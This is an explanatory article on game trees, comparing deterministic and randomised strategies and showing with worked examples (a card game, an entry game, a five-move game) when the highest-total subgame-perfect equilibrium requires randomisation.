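# When the best equilibrium of a game tree needs randomised strategies

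## What are deterministic and probabilistic strategies in a game tree?

A game tree, or extensive-form game, represents, move by move, a situation in which each player's result also depends on what the others do. The tree starts from a single point, branches at every choice, and ends in payoffs for the players. A player with a deterministic strategy decides in advance what to do at every point where they may have to choose. With a probabilistic strategy, the player leaves some choices to chance but sets the odds. For example, a poker player might bluff at random on one weak hand in three.

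An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Many games have several equilibria, and some give the players much more in total than others. In some trees the equilibrium with the highest total is deterministic, but in others it requires at least one player to randomise, and players who cannot or will not do so get less in total. To tell which kind a tree is, we first need to define exactly what a strategy is and which equilibria count.

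### A small tree

A card game in Sandholm's *Lecture Notes on Game Theory and Information Economics* (2019) has all the parts of a game tree. Two players stake $1 each. Chance deals player 1 a high or a low card, with probability 1/2 each, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then either folds, losing $1, or raises the stake to $2. After a raise, player 2 either folds, losing $1, or calls. If player 2 calls, player 1 wins $2 with the high card and loses $2 with the low one.

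The tree begins with a chance move that has two branches, one for each card. Each branch leads to a decision point where player 1 can fold or raise. Folding ends the game, and raising leads to a decision point where player 2 also has two actions. The tree therefore has six end points, two after a fold by player 1 and four after a raise.

Player 2 has two decision points but cannot tell which one the game has reached, because they differ only in the hidden card. An information set is a group of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart. Every point in the set must have the same available actions, or the player could use them to tell the points apart. Player 1, who knows the card, has two information sets of one point each. A game has perfect information if every player sees all earlier moves, so that every information set is a single point. The card game does not have perfect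 information, because Player 2's information set contains two points.

The payoffs are utilities, numbers scaled so that a player prefers the gamble with the higher average. Suppose utilities equal dollar amounts, player 1 raises on both cards, and player 2 always calls. Player 1's expected payoff is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−2) = 0. If player 1 folds the low card instead, the expected payoff is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2.

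### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A pure, or deterministic, strategy fixes one action at each of a player's information sets. In the card game, player 1 has four pure strategies and player 2 has two. A player with three information sets and two actions at each has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies.

The plan must cover all of the player's information sets, even those ruled out by the player's own earlier choices. Someone who intends to stop the game at the first move must still specify what they would do later had they gone on. Sandholm mentions two ways to make sense of this odd-looking requirement. The later instructions are a backup in case the player slips at the first move, or they describe what the opponents believe the player would do. The opponents need some such belief to choose their own moves.

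A player can randomise in two ways. In a mixed strategy, the player draws one whole pure strategy at random before play. In a behavioural strategy, the player draws an action at random at each information set, independently of the other draws. For the player with three information sets, a mixed strategy has eight weights that add up to one, so seven of them are free. A behavioural strategy needs only three numbers, one probability for each information set. With ten information sets, a mixed strategy needs 1,023 numbers and a behavioural strategy needs 10.

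The extra numbers in a mixed strategy describe correlation between a player's choices at different decision points. For example, a player can put weight 1/2 on "left everywhere" and 1/2 on "right everywhere", and independent draws at each point cannot reproduce these weights. The American mathematician Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that independent draws can still produce the same outcome probabilities if the player remembers their past moves and what they knew when making them.

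Kuhn's theorem concerns games with perfect recall, in which each player can, in Kuhn's wording, "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices". In such a game, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives every end point the same probability, whatever the other players do. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that most textbooks omit the converse, which Kuhn also proved: if every mixed strategy has such an equivalent, the game must have perfect recall. So the theorem fails for forgetful players, who can sometimes achieve more with a single random draw before play. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, proved both directions for continuous choices too, such as an offer anywhere between 0 and 1.

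### Converting one into the other

The conversion rule is short. Take an information set I and an action a available there. Let σ(I) be the total weight that the mixed strategy puts on pure strategies that allow play to reach I, and let σ(I, a) be the weight on those that also choose a at I. The behavioural strategy then plays a at I with probability

σ(I, a) / σ(I).

One of Sandholm's trees shows what the division does. Player 2 moves first and chooses L or R, and R ends the game. After L, player 1 chooses U or D, and D ends the game. After U, player 2 moves again and chooses l or r. Suppose player 2's mixed strategy has these weights:

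| Pure strategy | Ll | Lr | Rl | Rr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

At the first information set, L has probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Only Ll and Lr allow play to reach the second information set, and their combined probability is 2/3. Ll has probability 1/3, so l has probability (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2 at the second set. As a check, suppose player 1 plays U. Under the mixed strategy, the game ends at R, l and r with probability 1/3 each. Under the behavioural strategy, it ends at R with probability 1/3 and at l and r with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 each.

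Adding up every weight that goes with l gives too low a probability for the end point after l. The sum is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, so the end point would have probability 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18. The figure 5/12 would be right in a different tree, where player 1 moves first and that move decides which of player 2's two information sets comes up, because player 2's own choices would then rule out neither set.

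The rule works in general because terms cancel. With perfect recall, the same history of the player's own actions leads to every point in an information set, so σ(I) is a single number for the whole set. If a player passes through I₁, takes a₁, and next moves at I₂, then the pure strategies that allow I₂ are exactly those that allow I₁ and choose a₁ there. Hence σ(I₂) = σ(I₁, a₁). In the product of the behavioural probabilities along a path, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the weight of the pure strategies that follow the path to its end, which is the probability the mixed strategy gives to the player's part in the path.

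Multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices converts a behavioural strategy into a mixed strategy. If player 2 plays L with probability 1/2 and l with probability 1/3, independently, the weights on Ll, Lr, Rl and Rr are 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. Several mixed strategies can share one behavioural strategy. In the tree where player 1 moves first, the weights 1/3, 1/6, 0 and 1/2 also give L probability 1/2 and l probability 1/3. These weights correlate player 2's two choices, but the correlation has no effect because player 2 makes only one of them in any play of the game.

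The rule leaves a gap when player 2 puts all the weight on Rl and Rr. The second information set is then never reached, so the formula gives 0/0 and any probabilities can be used there. The choice doesn't change the chance of reaching each end point, but it matters for threats, because a threat is an instruction for a situation that never arises if the threat works.

### Equilibrium, credible threats and indifference

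A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise.

In equilibrium, a player who randomises at an information set that play can reach must be indifferent between the actions they mix. These actions must all have the same expected payoff, and no unused action can have a higher one. This is because the expected payoff of a random choice is the weighted average of the expected payoffs of the actions it mixes. If any available action had a higher expected payoff than one in the mix, the player could raise the average by shifting probability to the better action, so the original strategy would not be part of an equilibrium.

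The condition also gives a way to compute such equilibria. In the card game, player 1 always raises on a high card, because raising pays 1 or 2 and folding pays −1. Suppose player 1 raises on a low card with probability r, and player 2 calls a raise with probability c. On a low card, folding pays player 1 −1 and raising pays an average of −2c + (1 − c) = 1 − 3c, so the two are equal when c = 2/3. After a raise, the card is high with probability 1/(1 + r), so calling pays player 2 an average of (2r − 2)/(1 + r). Folding pays player 2 −1, so the two are equal when r = 1/3. Player 1 therefore bluffs by raising on a third of low cards, player 2 calls two-thirds of raises, and player 1 earns an average of 1/2 × 5/3 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1/3 of a dollar per round.

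Each player's probabilities come from the equation that makes the other player indifferent. Calling with probability c = 2/3 keeps player 1 indifferent, but player 2 would lose nothing by calling more or less often. For this reason, people have long doubted whether real players would keep to the probabilities in a randomised equilibrium.

Another weakness of Nash equilibrium in game trees is that it lets players make threats they would not carry out. In Sandholm's deterrence game, a firm decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives both −1, or accommodate, which gives both 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm enters and the incumbent accommodates. But if the incumbent's strategy is to fight with probability p, entering gives the firm an expected payoff of 1 − 2p, so staying out is a best response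 whenever p is at least 1/2. The firm staying out and the incumbent using any such p is also a Nash equilibrium, since the incumbent never has to act on the threat. These threats are hard to believe, because an incumbent who faced an entrant would accommodate.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules them out. A subgame is part of the tree that begins at a single decision point, contains everything after it, and does not split any information set. The whole game also counts as a subgame. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play gets there. In the deterrence game, the only such equilibrium is entry followed by accommodation.

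In a finite game with perfect information one can find these equilibria by backward induction:

1. Take a decision point followed only by end points.
2. Pick an action that is best for the player who moves there.
3. Put the resulting payoffs in place of the decision point.
4. Repeat until the start of the tree. At a chance move, take the average.

If no player faces a tie between best actions, the subgame-perfect equilibrium is unique. At a tie, the player can choose any of the tied actions or randomise between them. This choice generally affects the other players' expected payoffs, though not the player's own. The player can always choose deterministically at a tie, so every finite game with perfect information has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium.

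The number of equilibria ruled out by requiring threats to be credible depends on the tree. Sandholm works through a version with two possible entrants who decide in turn. Of its 64 combinations of pure strategies, 20 are Nash equilibria, and backward induction leaves only one. The three players earn a total of 4 in that equilibrium, compared with 5 in the Nash equilibria where threats keep both entrants out.

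### The best equilibrium

The best equilibrium is the one with the largest sum of expected payoffs among all equilibria of a stated kind. The choice of kind can change this sum. In the deterrence game, the sum is 3 for the best Nash equilibrium and 2 for the best subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Adding the players' payoffs also assumes that they share a common unit. A player's utilities represent their attitude to gambles, and multiplying them all by a positive number changes none of the player's choices. For example, two equilibria with payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie at 3. Doubling the first player's utilities leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but turns these payoffs into (4, 1) and (2, 2), so the first equilibrium now has the higher sum, 5 against 4. "Best" therefore makes sense only where payoffs are comparable between people, as with money that everyone values alike.

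Every finite game with perfect recall has a best equilibrium. This needs proof because a game can have infinitely many equilibria, and their total payoffs might approach a limit that none of them attains. The possible strategies form a closed and bounded set, because each is a finite list of probabilities. The equilibrium conditions are inequalities of the form "this deviation gives no higher payoff than the equilibrium strategy". Both sides vary continuously with the probabilities, and equality satisfies the condition, so the limit of a sequence of equilibria is also an equilibrium. The set of equilibria is therefore closed and bounded, and by Nash's theorem it is not empty. The total payoff is continuous, so it has a maximum on this set. The same argument covers subgame-perfect equilibria, which impose the inequalities in each of finitely many subgames. The argument assumes perfect recall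 because, as Foo and Schipper note, an equilibrium may not be attainable without it.

A two-player game of Sandholm's with simultaneous moves shows the closed set directly. The row player chooses T, M or D, and the column player chooses L, C or Q. Both players get 3 if they choose T and L or M and C, and both get 0 if they choose T and C or M and L. D is the row player's safe choice because it guarantees 2. Against D, the column player gets 2 from L or C and 0 from Q. Against T or M, Q gives the column player 2 and the row player 0.

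There are two pure equilibria, (T, L) and (M, C), each with a total of 6. There are also equilibria in which the row player plays D and the column player plays L with any probability from 1/3 to 2/3, each with a total of only 4. The endpoint 2/3 is included because T then gives the row player 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as D. The best equilibrium in this game is deterministic, so randomised equilibria are not inherently better.

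### Three different comparisons

"Does randomising help?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ within one game. It can ask about the best equilibrium, about what one player can guarantee against any opponent, or about what a player can get by committing to a strategy in public before the others choose. The card game and the deterrence game give these figures:

| | Card game, pure | Card game, randomised | Deterrence game, pure | Deterrence game, randomised |
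|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total in a Nash equilibrium | none exists | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| What player 1 (card game) or the incumbent can guarantee | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| What the same player gets by committing | 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 |

The payoff a strategy guarantees is its worst-case average payoff. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 0 by always calling if player 1 always raises, or by always folding if player 1 raises only on high cards. Raising on every high card and bluffing on a third of the low cards guarantees player 1 an average of 1/3. A player's punishment value is the lowest payoff to which the opponents can hold that player. For player 1 it is 1/3 if player 2 may randomise and 1/2 if not. The two randomised figures agree because, by the minmax theorem, the most a player can guarantee in a two-player game equals the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold that player,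 once both may randomise.

A player who can commit to a strategy may earn more than its guarantee, because the others respond in their own interest rather than to do the most harm. An incumbent that could bind itself to fight would keep the entrant out and earn 3, but its guarantee is only 1, since an opponent trying to harm it would enter anyway. In the card game, the commitment payoff and the guarantee are equal only because one player's gain is the other's loss.

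The randomisation gap is the difference or ratio between the value of the best equilibrium overall and that of the best pure equilibrium. The difference cannot be negative, because allowing randomisation can only add equilibria. A pure equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players may also deviate to random strategies, since the expected payoff of a random deviation is an average of the payoffs of pure deviations.

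Randomising can raise the total payoff of the best equilibrium only through incentives, by making it worthwhile for a player to do something they would otherwise avoid. If the players could agree on strategies and be trusted to follow them, randomising would never help. The total payoff from random strategies is an average of the totals from deterministic ones, so some deterministic combination does at least as well.

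The gap cannot be measured in the card game, because the game has no pure equilibrium. If player 2 always calls, player 1 should fold the low cards. Player 2 should then fold to every raise, so player 1 should raise on every card, and player 2 should go back to always calling. Setting the missing total at minus infinity would make the gap infinite, but that would suggest a large loss where there is nothing to compare. Randomising gives the game an equilibrium, but it cannot increase the players' combined payoff, because every outcome has a total of 0.

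In a finite tree with perfect information, backward induction always finds a deterministic equilibrium. Randomising also doesn't increase the payoff a player can guarantee. If the other players are treated as a single opponent trying to minimise that payoff, backward induction finds a deterministic strategy that guarantees as much as any random one. The best equilibrium may still need randomisation, because a player who is indifferent between moves can choose among them with probabilities that change what the other players want to do.

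## Can randomising improve the best equilibrium when every move is seen?

With perfect information, a random choice can affect the best equilibrium only where a player faces a tie between best actions.

### What a tie can do

Breaking a tie in favour of the higher total payoff can lead to an equilibrium with a lower total. *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-Player Game Trees* (Littman, Ravi and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which player 2 moves first and either ends the game at (1000, 4), where player 1's payoff comes first, or lets player 1 choose between (2, 3) and (2, 100). Player 1 gets 2 either way. If player 1 plans to choose (2, 100), which has the higher total, player 2 lets player 1 choose, and the game ends with a total of 102. If player 1 instead plans to choose (2, 3), player 2 prefers to end the game at once, and the total is 1,004.

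Choosing the locally better end point therefore gives the worse equilibrium. Player 1's threat to choose (2, 3) is credible because player 1 loses nothing by carrying it out. The threat also works if player 1 would choose (2, 3) only with some probability α above 96/97, because player 2 then expects 100 − 97α from letting player 1 choose, which is less than the 4 from stopping. Player 1 can randomise, but choosing (2, 3) for certain works just as well.

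A player who is indifferent between two moves can also use the choice to reward another player. In a game from *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (Megiddo, 2023), player 1 first decides whether player 2 gets 0 or 1, and player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets 0 or 1. Player 2's own payoff is already fixed by then, so either choice is rational. Suppose player 2 plans to give player 1 the same amount that player 1 gave. Player 1 then gives 1, and both players end with 1, the highest total in the tree. Megiddo calls this plan tit-for-tat and proposes such reciprocity as a way of settling ties. If player 2 always gave 1, player 1 would get 1 either way and have no reason to give 1.

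In both trees, the best way to break a tie is to choose one action with certainty, because the strongest available threat or reward is also the most useful. Randomising becomes necessary when each tied action, if chosen with certainty, gives some other player the wrong incentive.

### The entry game

The entry game has three players, but only two of them move. Player 1 chooses In or Out, and Out ends the game with payoffs (1, 0, 0). After In, player 2 chooses either a, with payoffs (0, 0, M) for some M above 2, or b, with payoffs (2, 0, 0).

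Suppose player 1 is an inventor, player 2 is a judge with no stake in the case, and player 3 is the public. The inventor can do safe work worth 1 or develop an invention. If the judge upholds the patent, the inventor earns 2. If the judge strikes it down, the inventor earns nothing and the public gets the invention for free, which is worth M to them.

Player 2 gets 0 in every case and can choose either action. If player 2 is sure to choose a, entering would make the total M but give player 1 nothing, so player 1 stays out and the total is 1. If player 2 is sure to choose b, player 1 enters and the total is 2. These are the only pure equilibria, so the best pure total is 2, however large M is.

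Now let player 2 choose a with probability q. Entering gives player 1 an expected payoff of

0 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 − 2q,

and player 1 is willing to enter as long as this is at least 1, so q can be at most 1/2. If player 1 enters, the expected total is

2(1 − q) + Mq = 2 + (M − 2)q.

Because M is above 2, the total rises with q, and the best choice is the largest probability that still keeps player 1 in the game. At q = 1/2 the total is 1 + M/2. With M = 10 the figures are:

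| Probability of a | Player 1's payoff from In | Player 1's choice | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | In | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | In | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | In (indifferent) | 6 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | Out | 1 |

As long as player 1 enters, the total is a linear function of q, so it is highest at one end of the range of q. If player 1 had to enter, the best q would be 0 or 1, and player 2 would not need to randomise. Because player 1 can stay out, q can be at most 1/2, and the best q is that limit. More generally, if Out gives player 1 an amount w and b gives player 1 a larger amount r, the limit is q = 1 − w/r. Player 2 can therefore play a more often when r is larger or w is smaller.

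At q = 1/2, player 1 is indifferent but must enter for the total to reach 6. This is a minor weakness, because at q = 0.49 entering is worth 1.02 to player 1, who then strictly prefers it, and the total is still 5.92. Player 2's indifference matters more, because player 2's payoffs give no reason to choose one q over another.

The gain also depends on player 1 having to move before it learns how the coin landed. Suppose instead that player 2 flips the coin first and player 1 sees the result. Player 1 then stays out if the coin selects a and enters if it selects b, for an average total of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5. This is less than the total of 2 that player 2 could secure by always choosing b, because randomising between the two pure equilibria only averages their totals, and an average cannot exceed the larger one.

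In the M = 10 equilibrium, player 1 gets 1 on average and player 3 gets 5. No single end point divides the payoffs this way, because a gives everything to player 3 and b gives player 3 nothing, but a coin flip between a and b does so on average. If player 3 could promise to pay player 1 for entering, randomising would be unnecessary. Player 2 could always choose a, player 3 could pass on a little over 1, and the total would be the full 10. Randomising is a less efficient substitute for this payment, since half the time the game ends at b, where the total is only 2.

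Megiddo's idea of settling ties by reciprocity gives no clear answer here. In his terms, a choice is friendly to another player if, among the chooser's best actions, it is the best for that player. With three players, a is friendly to player 3 and unfriendly to player 1, and b is the reverse. Megiddo suggests measuring how friendly each choice is to compare players, but a rule that then picks one action with certainty still leads to a total of 1 or 2.

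### When the randomising player gains too

In the entry game, the large gain goes to a bystander and the player who randomises gets nothing, but neither feature is essential. Suppose a project goes ahead only if players 1 and 2 both agree to it. Player 1 first chooses whether to stay or leave with 0.4. If player 1 stays, player 2 has the same choice. If either leaves, the other two players get 0. If both stay, player 3 gives one of them a prize worth 1 and gets 5 from the project whoever wins.

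If player 3 is certain to choose player 1, player 2 leaves. Player 1 would then get 0 by staying, so player 1 leaves first. If player 3 is certain to choose player 2, player 1 leaves straight away. Every pure equilibrium therefore has a total of 0.4. If player 3 gives the prize to player 1 with probability q, player 1 stays if q is at least 0.4, and player 2 stays if 1 − q is at least 0.4. Both therefore stay if q is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the total is 1 + 5 = 6. Player 3 is indifferent about who wins but wants the project to happen, and earns 5 instead of 0 by making the award random.

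In both examples, the best pure total would be no higher if we also allowed Nash equilibria with threats that are not credible, because the player who gets too little on the path would still leave it. Research has found the same need for randomising among Nash equilibria in games played on graphs, where play can return to an earlier position and may never end. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011) gives a game with three players who move one at a time, in which one player gets 1 in a randomised Nash equilibrium but never more than 0 in a pure one. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009) shows that pure strategies cannot reproduce every Nash equilibrium in games with chance moves, even if we only ask whether a given player wins or loses with probability 1.

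### The five-move game

Randomising can matter even with two players, but it works differently. In the five-move game, the players take turns deciding whether to stop. Player 1's payoff is again listed first.

1. Player 1 takes (2, H) or passes.
2. Player 2 takes (3, 1) or passes.
3. Player 1 takes (1, 0) or passes.
4. Player 2 takes (4, 2) or passes.
5. Player 1 picks (0, 1) or (0, 3).

Let H be above 4, so that (2, H) has the highest total in the tree. The only tie is at the last move, where player 1 gets 0 either way. Backward induction gives one pure equilibrium for each way of breaking it:

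| | If player 1 would pick (0, 1) | If player 1 would pick (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Move 4, player 2 | takes (4, 2), as 2 > 1 | passes, as 3 > 2 |
| Move 3, player 1 | passes, as 4 > 1 | takes (1, 0), as 1 > 0 |
| Move 2, player 2 | passes, as 2 > 1 | takes (3, 1), as 1 > 0 |
| Move 1, player 1 | passes, as 4 > 2 | passes, as 3 > 2 |
| Outcome | (4, 2), total 6 | (3, 1), total 4 |

Player 1 passes at the start in both cases, so no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium ends at (2, H), even if H is a million. In the second column, player 1's final choice would give player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 1, yet player 2 ends up with 1 instead of 2. The prospect of getting 3 leads player 2 to pass at move 4, so player 1 stops at move 3, and player 2 therefore takes 1 at move 2.

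Suppose instead that player 1 would pick each of the last two outcomes with probability 1/2. Passing at move 4 then gives player 2 an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2, the same as taking (4, 2). Player 2 is now indifferent too, and can take (4, 2) with any probability t. The rest follows with t = 3/8:

- Reaching move 4 is worth 3/8 × 4 + 5/8 × 0 = 1.5 to player 1 and 2 to player 2.
- At move 3, player 1 passes, because 1.5 is more than 1.
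- At move 2, player 2 passes, because 2 is more than 1.
- At move 1, passing is worth 1.5 to player 1, who therefore takes (2, H).

Each choice is optimal at the point where it would be made, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Its total is 2 + H, which for H = 10 is 12, twice the best pure total.

### Why neither certain choice works

Player 1 will take (2, H) only if the other moves make passing at the start worth no more than 2 to player 1. Making the end of the game as bad as possible for player 1 does not achieve this. If player 1 expects less than 1 after move 3, player 1 will stop at move 3 and take (1, 0). Player 2 would get 0 from this, so player 2 takes (3, 1) one move earlier, and player 1 gets 3 for passing at the start.

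The expected payoff from reaching move 4 must therefore be low enough to discourage passing at the start and high enough to make player 1 go on at move 3. In numbers, 4t has to lie between 1 and 2, so t has to lie between 1/4 and 1/2. Deterministic play at move 4 gives player 1 either 4 or 0, one too high and the other too low. With player 1 randomising equally at the end, the results for H = 10 are:

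| Probability t that player 2 takes (4, 2) | What follows | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Player 1 would stop at move 3, so player 2 takes (3, 1) | 4 |
| From 1/4 to 1/2 | Player 1 takes (2, 10) at once | 12 |
| Above 1/2 | Player 1 passes, and play reaches move 4 | 2 + 4t, at most 6 |

At the two boundary values, player 1 is indifferent at one move, and the table assumes that player 1 then makes the choice that supports the best total. Player 2's probability can vary widely without affecting the outcome, but player 1's probability at the last move must be exactly 1/2. Any other value gives player 2 a strict preference at move 4 and brings back one of the two pure equilibria.

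The two players also rank this equilibrium and the pure ones in opposite ways. Player 2 gets H instead of 1 or 2, while player 1 gets 2 instead of 3 or 4. Player 1's own random choice at the last move supports the equilibrium that is worse for player 1. Player 1 loses nothing by randomising at that move, so the choice is consistent with subgame perfection. But player 1 has good reason to hope that everyone expects a different equilibrium. This equilibrium is "best" only in the sense that it has the highest total payoff.

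### Credibility creates the need

If threats did not have to be credible, the players could reach (2, H) without randomising. Suppose player 1 takes (2, H) at the start and player 2 plans to pass at moves 2 and 4. Player 1 has no reason to deviate, because after passing at the start player 1 could get at most 1, by stopping at move 3. Player 2 never gets to move, so a change in player 2's plan alone would not affect the outcome. This is a pure Nash equilibrium with a total payoff of 2 + H.

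Its weakness lies in what the players would do if player 1 did pass at the start. The strategies must also say what player 1 would do later, and each possibility makes some instruction irrational:

- If player 1 would take (1, 0) at move 3, player 2 should not pass at move 2, which gives 0 when stopping gives 1.
- If player 1 would pass at move 3 and then pick (0, 1), player 2 should not pass at move 4, which gives 1 when stopping gives 2.
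- If player 1 would pass at move 3 and then pick (0, 3), player 2 is right to pass at move 4, but player 1 should have stopped at move 3 to get 1 instead of 0.

Randomising repairs the threat without changing the outcome. Player 1 takes (2, H) with certainty in both equilibria, so an observer could not tell them apart, however many rounds they watched. But in the entry game with q = 1/2, an observer would see a in about half the rounds.

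### A published game and a card game

Littman and colleagues built a two-player tree in which the best equilibrium needs randomising, and it works in the same way. Player 1 has a tie at the last move. Breaking it one way leads to a total payoff of 4, and breaking it the other way leads to 6. If player 1 chooses each option with equal probability, player 2 becomes indifferent one move earlier. Player 2 can then also randomise equally, which makes reaching that move worth 1.5 to player 1. The remaining choices are deterministic and lead to a total payoff of 7.

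The researchers also tested whether such cases occur in a game that people play. They used a two-player version of the card game Oh Hell in which both hands lie open, so every move is seen. Each player first declares how many rounds they will win. A player who wins exactly that number gets 10 points plus the number declared, and a player who misses it loses the same amount. The two declarations must not add up to the number of cards each player holds, so at least one player must miss.

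The scoring produces many ties. A player who can no longer meet the declaration loses the same amount whatever they play from then on, while their remaining cards may still decide whether the opponent succeeds. The researchers dealt 1,000 random hands and computed, for each, the best equilibrium overall and the best deterministic one:

| | 4 cards each | 5 cards each |
|---|---|---|
| Hands with more than one equilibrium | 30% | 52% |
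| Hands where the best total needs randomising | 7.6% | 11.8% |

So games whose best equilibrium needs randomising also occur outside specially built trees. The researchers did build in the ties, in that their scoring allows only a few results, and payoffs measured in finer units would produce fewer ties. Without ties there would be only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels (2002) call a well-known fact in *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games*.

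Randomising improved only the total in these hands. Littman and colleagues also looked for the equilibrium that was best for player 1, the one that was best for player 2, the one with the highest payoff for any single player, and the one that gave the worse-off player the most. Deterministic strategies did as well as random ones on all four measures in every hand. This doesn't hold for every game, since player 2's best equilibrium in the five-move game also needs randomising.

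### Splitting a surplus and tempering a threat

The entry game and the five-move game show two ways in which a random choice can raise the best total. In the entry game, it splits a surplus that no single outcome can split, so that a player who would otherwise leave gets enough to stay. In the five-move game, it produces a threat of intermediate strength, when the available certain responses are too mild or so harsh that they fail. With M = 10 and H = 10, the totals are:

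| | Entry game | Five-move game |
|---|---|---|
| Best pure subgame-perfect equilibrium | 2 | 6 |
| Best pure Nash equilibrium | 2 | 12 |
| Best subgame-perfect equilibrium with randomising | 6 | 12 |
| Highest total at any end point | 10 | 12 |

Splitting a surplus requires the random choice to happen in actual play, so the game sometimes ends at the outcome with the lower total. This is why the best equilibrium of the entry game has an expected total of only 6, even though one end point has a total of 10. A threat that succeeds doesn't lower the total in this way, because nobody carries it out.

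Which of the two is possible depends on the number of players. In a finite two-player tree with perfect information, the best subgame-perfect equilibrium never needs a random choice by a player on the path of play. Suppose such an equilibrium has one, and player 1 makes the earliest. Player 1 is indifferent between the actions in the mix, so player 1 can instead choose for certain the one that gives player 2 the most. Player 1's expected payoff stays the same, and player 2's stays the same or rises. Earlier moves on the path are still best choices, because following the path gives neither player less than before and the alternatives have not changed. The strategies after the dropped actions are also unchanged, so they remain equilibria of their subgames. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with at least as high a total payoff, and repeating the step further down the path removes every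 random choice by a player.

The argument fails with a third player. In the entry game, player 2 is indifferent between a and b, but players 1 and 3 disagree about which player 2 should choose. Replacing the coin flip with a would help player 3 if player 1 still entered, but player 1 would stop entering. Player 1 would do better if player 2 switched to b, but player 3 would lose M/2. With two players, the indifferent player can choose the action the other prefers, which can only make the other more willing to stay on the path.

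The same step cannot remove the random choices in the five-move game, because they are off the path, where giving the other player more can change the outcome. If player 1 replaces the even mix at move 5 with (0, 3), which is better for player 2, the threat no longer works and the outcome changes from (2, H) to (3, 1).

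## When is deterministic play enough?

In the entry game and the five-move game, a player is indifferent between outcomes that someone else cares about, and a coin flip at that point changes what the others want to do. This cannot happen in some kinds of tree, and in some others it can happen but a deterministic equilibrium is just as good.

### When all players have the same payoff

If all players receive the same payoff as one another at every end point, the game has a best equilibrium in pure strategies, even if the players have different information, move at the same time or forget what they once knew. This holds as long as no play of the game passes through the same information set twice.

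For example, two friends want to meet. The weather is dry or wet with probability 1/2 each, and only player 1 sees it before leaving home. Each friend goes to the park or the café. Both get 6 if they meet in the park on a dry day, 2 if they meet in the café in any weather, and 0 otherwise. Let player 1 choose the park with probability d on a dry day and w on a wet day, and let player 2 choose it with probability y. The expected payoff to each of them is

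3dy + (1 − d)(1 − y) + (1 − w)(1 − y).

No term contains the same probability twice. If we hold two of the probabilities fixed, the payoff is therefore a straight line in the third, and it is highest when that probability is 0 or 1. Starting from three coin flips, we can remove the randomness one step at a time:

| Step | d | w | y | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
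| Best d | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.75 |
| Best w | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Best y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The friends end up with a deterministic plan. Player 2 always goes to the park, and player 1 joins on dry days and sits in the café on wet ones.

The same reasoning works in any tree of this kind. The probability of an end point is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. If each play meets an information set at most once, each set contributes at most one factor to the product, so the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one set. Putting all the weight at that set on a best action therefore cannot lower the payoff. Doing this at every information set in turn, starting from a combination of strategies with the highest possible payoff, gives a pure combination with the same payoff. This pure combination is also an equilibrium, because no other combination, including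 any that a deviation could produce, is better for anyone.

The argument has to start from the best combination. If player 2 initially goes to the park only one time in ten, the same steps end with both friends always in the café, which is worth 2. That is an equilibrium too, since neither friend gains by going to the park alone. So the argument proves that a pure strategy combination is best, but improving one choice at a time may not find it.

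Deterministic play is still enough when threats must be credible. The players can choose a best combination of pure strategies in each of the smallest subgames, replace each subgame with its value, and work back to the start. The resulting plan is optimal in every subgame. Deterministic play is also enough when the players' payoffs differ, as long as each is the common payoff multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

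Researchers who plan for teams know this result from the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a model in which each member of a team acts on partial information. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) notes that a Dec-POMDP with a finite number of periods is a game tree with hidden information and identical interests. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves in a different way that the team always has an optimal pure plan. The proof converts each member's behavioural strategy into a mixed one, which makes the team's expected payoff an average over pure plans. For games in which each player acts once on a private observation, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that an optimal randomised plan mixes only optimal deterministic plans.

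The argument also applies to a team of one. If everyone else's strategy is fixed, the remaining player faces a tree in which only that player and chance move. A best response therefore never has to be random, even for a player with imperfect recall. Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016) state this result in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*.

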